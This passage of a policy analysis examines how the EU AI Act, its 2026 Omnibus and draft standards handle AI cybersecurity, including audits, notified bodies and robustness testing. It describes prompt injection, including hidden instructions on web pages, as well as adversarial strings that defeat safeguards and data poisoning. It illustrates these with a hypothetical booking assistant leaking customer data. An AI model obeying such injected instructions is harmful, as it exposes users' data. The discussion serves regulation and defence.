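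Legislators could have avoided some of this vagueness without naming any technique, by defining "model flaws" and stating whether cybersecurity requires organisational measures. New attacks would not have made either provision outdated. They can make specific defences outdated, so the Act was right to be less specific than the task force about which defences to use.

### Generative AI and the December 2023 agreement

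By the time Polito and Pupillo returned to the subject in February 2024, ChatGPT had made a simpler kind of attack possible, called prompt injection. An attacker gives a language model hostile instructions, either directly in the chat or hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, and can then take control of what the model produces. Polito and Pupillo thought a person with average technical skills could do this, and they expected users to share successful tricks on social media. They also described a more demanding method, in which attackers automatically generate strings of text that defeat a model's safeguards when added to a request.

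They also worried about phishing, deepfakes used for identity fraud, and malware that rewrites its own code to avoid detection. They cited a warning that the vulnerabilities of language models, together with the way companies develop and distribute the models, could cause a "systemic cybersecurity crisis".

The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for foundation models. The provisional agreement of 9 December 2023 added transparency duties for them and a stricter regime for "high impact" ones. Polito and Pupillo considered agreement on generative AI essential.

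The final Act calls these models general-purpose AI models, and its rules for them have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them by simulating attacks and to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues point out that the accompanying recital lists model theft, accidental leaks and the circumvention of safety measures. The last covers much of what Polito and Pupillo feared from hostile prompts.

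Smaller models are exempt from these security duties. Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on a small, freely available model, and a hidden instruction on a hotel's web page makes the assistant reveal a customer's details. Article 55 would not apply, because the model poses no systemic risk, and neither would Article 15, because a booking assistant is not a high-risk system. The company would still be responsible for the leak under data protection law.

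The Act sets no explicit robustness requirement even for the largest models. Nolte and colleagues find nothing in Article 55 about unintentional failures, such as errors caused by noisy or unfamiliar data, although research suggests that general-purpose models fail in these ways too. If a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, Article 15 applies to the system as a whole.

Polito and Pupillo also proposed an EU unit to curate large datasets, which could have made poisoned training data less common, but the Act did not create one. The Act does require people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but fraudsters are unlikely to comply.

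In 2026, members of the European Parliament were still questioning whether EU rules were adequate for the newest AI models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, replied that the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act together would ensure a high level of cybersecurity for AI systems with systemic risks. She acknowledged that discussions on a revised Cybersecurity Act might still reveal gaps, including some related to AI.

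## Who should check AI systems, and against which standards

Spanou's assurance depends on somebody checking that providers comply. The task force wanted ENISA to coordinate cybersecurity checks through certification, in which an assessor checks a product against published requirements and issues a certificate if it meets them. Pupillo and his colleagues recommended assessing products before deployment and throughout their life.

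The EU's Cybersecurity Act made ENISA a permanent agency in 2019 and created a framework for EU-wide certificates. ENISA drafts the schemes, and other bodies assess the products. Pupillo and colleagues expected AI to become so widespread that national efforts would need a European body to oversee them. They also saw voluntary certification as a weakness of the framework, because suppliers had little reason to pay for a certificate unless customers asked for one.

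The recommendation appears in their list on using AI for cybersecurity, not the list on securing AI, so strictly it concerns products such as intrusion detectors. But their reasons apply to any AI system that someone might attack.

### Audits and regulators

The task force wanted organisations to make their models fully auditable at the point of failure and to keep the information for later analysis, for example by a court, because an earlier certificate does little to explain why a system failed. If the X-ray tool missed a collapsed lung, an investigator would want the scan, the tool's output and the exact version of the model that produced it. This is easy to provide if the model never changes, but a supplier that retrained its model every night would have to keep 365 versions a year.

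The members who objected to the cost had a reasonable point about small companies and low-stakes products. The task force had accepted a similar argument about detailed operating logs, which it wanted mainly for life-critical systems, but it did not limit this duty in the same way. Limiting it to systems that can seriously harm people would have answered much of the objection.

Pupillo and colleagues quote Joanna Bryson's reply to the worry that neural networks are too opaque to audit. Companies cannot read their employees' synapses either, she says, but they still account for what their staff do using financial records, access permissions and records of executive decisions. She thinks the same procedures can keep AI under control.

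Audits can also conflict with security, because publishing a model or its data for outsiders to check also helps attackers. Marcus Comiter gives the example of AI that helps courts decide on bail, which needs to be both secure and demonstrably fair. The task force suggested letting only a trusted third party carry out such audits. Its recommendation does not specify who would choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor paid by the provider has a reason to be lenient.

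In February 2024, Pupillo and Polito extended the idea to language models. They wanted authorised and qualified auditors to have regular access to the companies that provide these models, and to their datasets, to avoid a single point of failure. They did not elaborate, but they were probably concerned that thousands of products may run on one company's model and share its flaws.

The rules also need enforcement. The GDPR had greatly increased the work of national data protection authorities, but Pupillo and colleagues observed that not all of them had received enough extra money and staff. They warned that weak enforcement reduces public trust and makes companies less likely to comply. Powers and resources also varied between countries. The group expected "no effective pan-European AI regulation" without coordinated support for skills and funding. They said even a well-funded regulator could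 not follow every aspect of AI security in every firm, so they also wanted outside audits.

### Microsoft's advice on standards

Microsoft's team in the task force wrote the report's section on standards. It distinguishes three kinds:

- **Foundational standards** establish shared terms and concepts, so that two engineers mean the same thing by "robustness".
- **Technical interoperability standards** let different systems communicate. Microsoft's team expected open-source projects to do much of this work in the short term, because AI was changing so quickly.
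- **Management standards** describe how an organisation should govern itself and how it can demonstrate good practice.

The team considered management standards the most relevant to cybersecurity. They cover who is responsible, how to assess and reduce risks, how to put the measures into practice and how to evaluate the results. Evaluation was the least mature part, since standard ways to measure robustness and security were still largely under development in 2021. A company could therefore follow a management standard carefully and still sell a model that fails when its input is slightly altered, for example with a strip of tape.

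Microsoft's team advised policymakers to clarify how existing cybersecurity rules apply to AI and to identify sensitive uses that need clearer guidance. For other uses, except in areas where AI policy had matured, it suggested considering voluntary consensus standards as a "non-regulatory approach". Microsoft sells AI, and large companies can easily spare engineers for standards committees, so its interest in this advice is a reason to read it carefully, though not proof that it is wrong.

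The call for assessment before deployment is best read as setting conditions for certification. Certification was itself voluntary, so this reading reconciles the call with voluntary standards. A company that wanted a certificate would have to accept an assessment before launch and further ones afterwards, while the maker of a simple spam filter could ignore the scheme. Microsoft's advice is best read as leaving room for compulsory checks on sensitive products such as the X-ray tool.

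Read this way, the two are compatible, and together they resemble the AI Act, which has binding rules for high-risk systems and few for most others. But in one sentence of the report, the task force asks for assessment "prior to any deployments", which is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's advice. So is the suitability test it wanted for every system.

### Who assesses what under the final Act

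The Act's outside assessors are called notified bodies. They are organisations, often private testing companies, that a member state has authorised to assess products. Article 43 determines when a provider needs one.

| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses other than biometrics | Recruitment tool | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Software that identifies stadium visitors from camera images | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
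| Biometric systems in other cases | The same software without those standards | A notified body |
| AI in products under EU safety law | X-ray tool | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing. For biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority replaces the notified body.

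The provider of a recruitment tool can put it on sale without having anyone outside the company examine it. The provider first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then compares the technical file with the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring after sale match the file. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

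A notified body assessing a biometric system reviews the provider's quality management system and technical file. It can ask for the training data, and it can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically require a notified body. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead where the product law allows it. The X-ray tool would normally need a notified body anyway, because EU medical device law requires one for most diagnostic software.

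A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that a system makes as it learns do not count as substantial if the provider described them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This spares providers a new assessment after every update, but it is hard to predict what a system will learn from hostile users, as Microsoft found with its chatbot Tay.

Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under a recognised Cybersecurity Act scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. The presumption does not extend to the article's accuracy and robustness requirements. A certificate that covers password protection but not poisoned training data would help only with password protection.

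Under the other law, the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system that meets the act's essential cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. A company selling recruitment software for customers to install could use this route, but the supplier of the X-ray tool could not, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to medical devices.

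### What the task force got

High-risk systems must pass an assessment before sale, as the task force wanted, but many providers will assess their own systems. The task force recommended "certification" without specifying an outside assessor, but the word ordinarily implies one. In that sense, self-assessment falls short of the recommendation.

ENISA's role is smaller than the task force hoped. It drafts voluntary certification schemes for providers and has a permanent seat on the forum that advises the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. In *The risk of unreliable standards*, Casarosa (2024) regrets that the final text dropped the Parliament's proposal for direct dialogue between ENISA and the Board on emerging cybersecurity problems.

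The Act comes closer to the task force's position on confidential audits. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities can inspect a provider's documentation and training data, and can demand source code if other ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient. They must keep what they see confidential, so they can act much like the task force's trusted third party.

The records needed to audit a system after a failure may no longer exist. Providers must keep the technical file for ten years, but operating logs only have to be kept for six months. If a patient's family sued a year after the X-ray tool missed a collapsed lung, the log of that scan might be gone unless another law required the hospital or supplier to keep it.

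The Act also requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and expertise, as Pupillo and colleagues wanted. But the European Parliament and Council acknowledge delays in setting up both national governance and conformity assessment. Their Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, which should reduce differences between countries. It also calls for enough permanent expert staff at the AI Office.

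As a stopgap, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. Bodies that want to continue will need full designation under the AI Act by then.

For language models, the EU has moved towards the audits Pupillo and Polito requested. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. A voluntary EU code of practice also commits providers of the most advanced models to using qualified independent evaluators. The Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that most of the leading evaluators are based outside the EU. The Commission plans to propose criteria for evaluators and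 to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which will not be a conformity assessment body. These evaluators would test models and their safeguards, but Pupillo and Polito also wanted access to datasets.

### The standards in December 2026

The standards are late even for the postponed start dates, which are December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026), the Commission requested them in May 2023 from two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

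By then the EU had one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management, so it is a management standard in the sense used by Microsoft's team. The presumption of conformity it gives a provider applies to how the provider runs its organisation, not to whether its product resists attack.

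Until harmonised standards or common specifications cover the remaining requirements, providers of biometric systems cannot choose to assess their own systems and must use a notified body. Publishing the standards could therefore reduce outside scrutiny of some of the most sensitive systems the Act covers.

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*), is the closest to the task force's concerns. It went to public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment on a draft, on 7 May 2026. It is still listed as unpublished and not harmonised, with publication forecast for 12 January 2027.

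Publication alone will not give providers a presumption of compliance. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine the annex that links a standard to the law. National bodies then vote on the final text, and the Commission must cite it. Even if all of this happened by the forecast date, providers of stand-alone systems would have less than eleven months to apply the standard before their duties begin.

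The draft follows the task force's recommendations more closely than the Act does. It sets out separate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control model flaws and each kind of attack named in Article 15. It also has separate tests for resistance to poisoning and to adversarial examples, and specifies events in a system's life that trigger testing. One clause covers how much testers should assume an attacker knows, which could prevent another mistake like the one over defensive distillation.

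The draft excludes conventional IT security, so it would not cover a stolen password at a bank. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical file. This flexibility makes sense while defences are immature, but the provider of a recruitment tool, for example, would decide for itself whether its justification was good enough.

### The dispute over relying on standards

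Casarosa, of the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, argues that the Act leaves too much to standards that may be neither transparent nor up to date. CEN and CENELEC receive the Commission's requests for standards and also belong to the advisory forum that the Commission consults about those requests. Casarosa is even more critical of common specifications, because the Commission can decide their content after consulting only the forum, and the Act sets no date for revising them. An outdated specification could leave systems vulnerable to attacks that researchers already know how to stop.

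Part of this criticism is overstated. Article 15 covers attacks on systems in use, not just training as Casarosa claims. It includes adversarial examples, which are attacks on systems in use, and confidentiality attacks, which include Casarosa's own example of an attacker copying a model by studying its answers.

Later events give more support to the concern about transparency. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

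Bisconti and Galisai, of Sapienza University of Rome, argue that without standards, every provider would have to devise its own proof of compliance, and every assessor would have to judge unfamiliar evidence that is hard to compare across providers. A legal duty to be robust becomes workable only when someone specifies the tests, the records and the criteria for passing.

They concede that this is difficult for AI. The same model can give different answers to the same input, providers often do not control all their data, and models can score well on many benchmarks through superficial pattern matching. A single test at launch is also weak evidence about a model that changes every month. They would therefore require stable measurements instead of identical outputs. Suppose a laboratory attacks the X-ray tool in five runs of 100 altered scans each, and the attack succeeds 4, 6, 5, 7 and 3 times.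 The laboratory would report the average success rate of 5% and the spread, and another laboratory should get a similar result.

That still leaves open whether 5% is acceptable. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot settle this, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation may be intolerable in medicine. They want general standards to define the tests and sector standards to set the limits. They would also have providers regularly update the simulated attacks used in testing to keep up with new threats. This partly addresses Casarosa's worry about outdated standards, since the attacks could change without a new standard each time.

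Their case for having standards is convincing. Without a standard, a provider would still have to comply with Article 15 but would have less idea of what compliance means. However, this does not settle who should write the standards or how openly, which is Casarosa's stronger point. Together, these are good reasons to open up the committees rather than abandon their work.

Sector limits for a product like the X-ray tool are likely to take longer. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and product safety law. Those standards are supposed to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, and the EU has so far cited only one of these, on quality management.
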